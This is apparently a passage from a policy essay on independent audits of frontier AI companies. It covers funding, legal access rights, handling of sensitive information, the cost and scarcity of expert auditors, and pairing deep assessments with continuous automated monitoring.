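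Gujarat's experience suggests that payment deserves more than that, but Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, while only a few companies build frontier AI. If there were five, an auditor that offended one would lose a fifth of its possible clients. Random assignment would help less with so few auditors, but a central fund and unannounced rechecks could still work.

Auditors may find access harder to secure than money. AI companies usually negotiate access contract by contract and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public. An auditor who relies on a company's voluntary cooperation may hesitate to publish a damaging finding, even if someone else pays the fee. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. A legal right of access would protect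 auditors better, because a company couldn't withdraw it after a bad report.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details that would help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That could work if the auditor chose and tested the AI. If the company's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would be relying on the company's system to select what to include.

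Expertise is scarce because an auditor must understand the work about as well as the people who do it, and AI companies want to hire the same people. An audit at the second level would take months. Ten specialists working for six months at $500,000 a year each, for example, would cost $2.5 million. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a small developer might not be able to, and paying more would not quickly produce more specialists. Waiting periods for former employees would make the shortage worse, because former employees know the most about how these companies work.

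One response is to form teams from several organisations, so that former employees can explain a company's systems while people with no ties to it decide what to report. Another is to automate more of the audit. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring between the deeper assessments, because a finding can go out of date within days. The company should run this monitoring itself and the auditor should test it, to avoid the self-review problem of the nightly payment test. The auditors would also need regular practice without their tools, or they could gradually lose the expertise that made them hard to replace.
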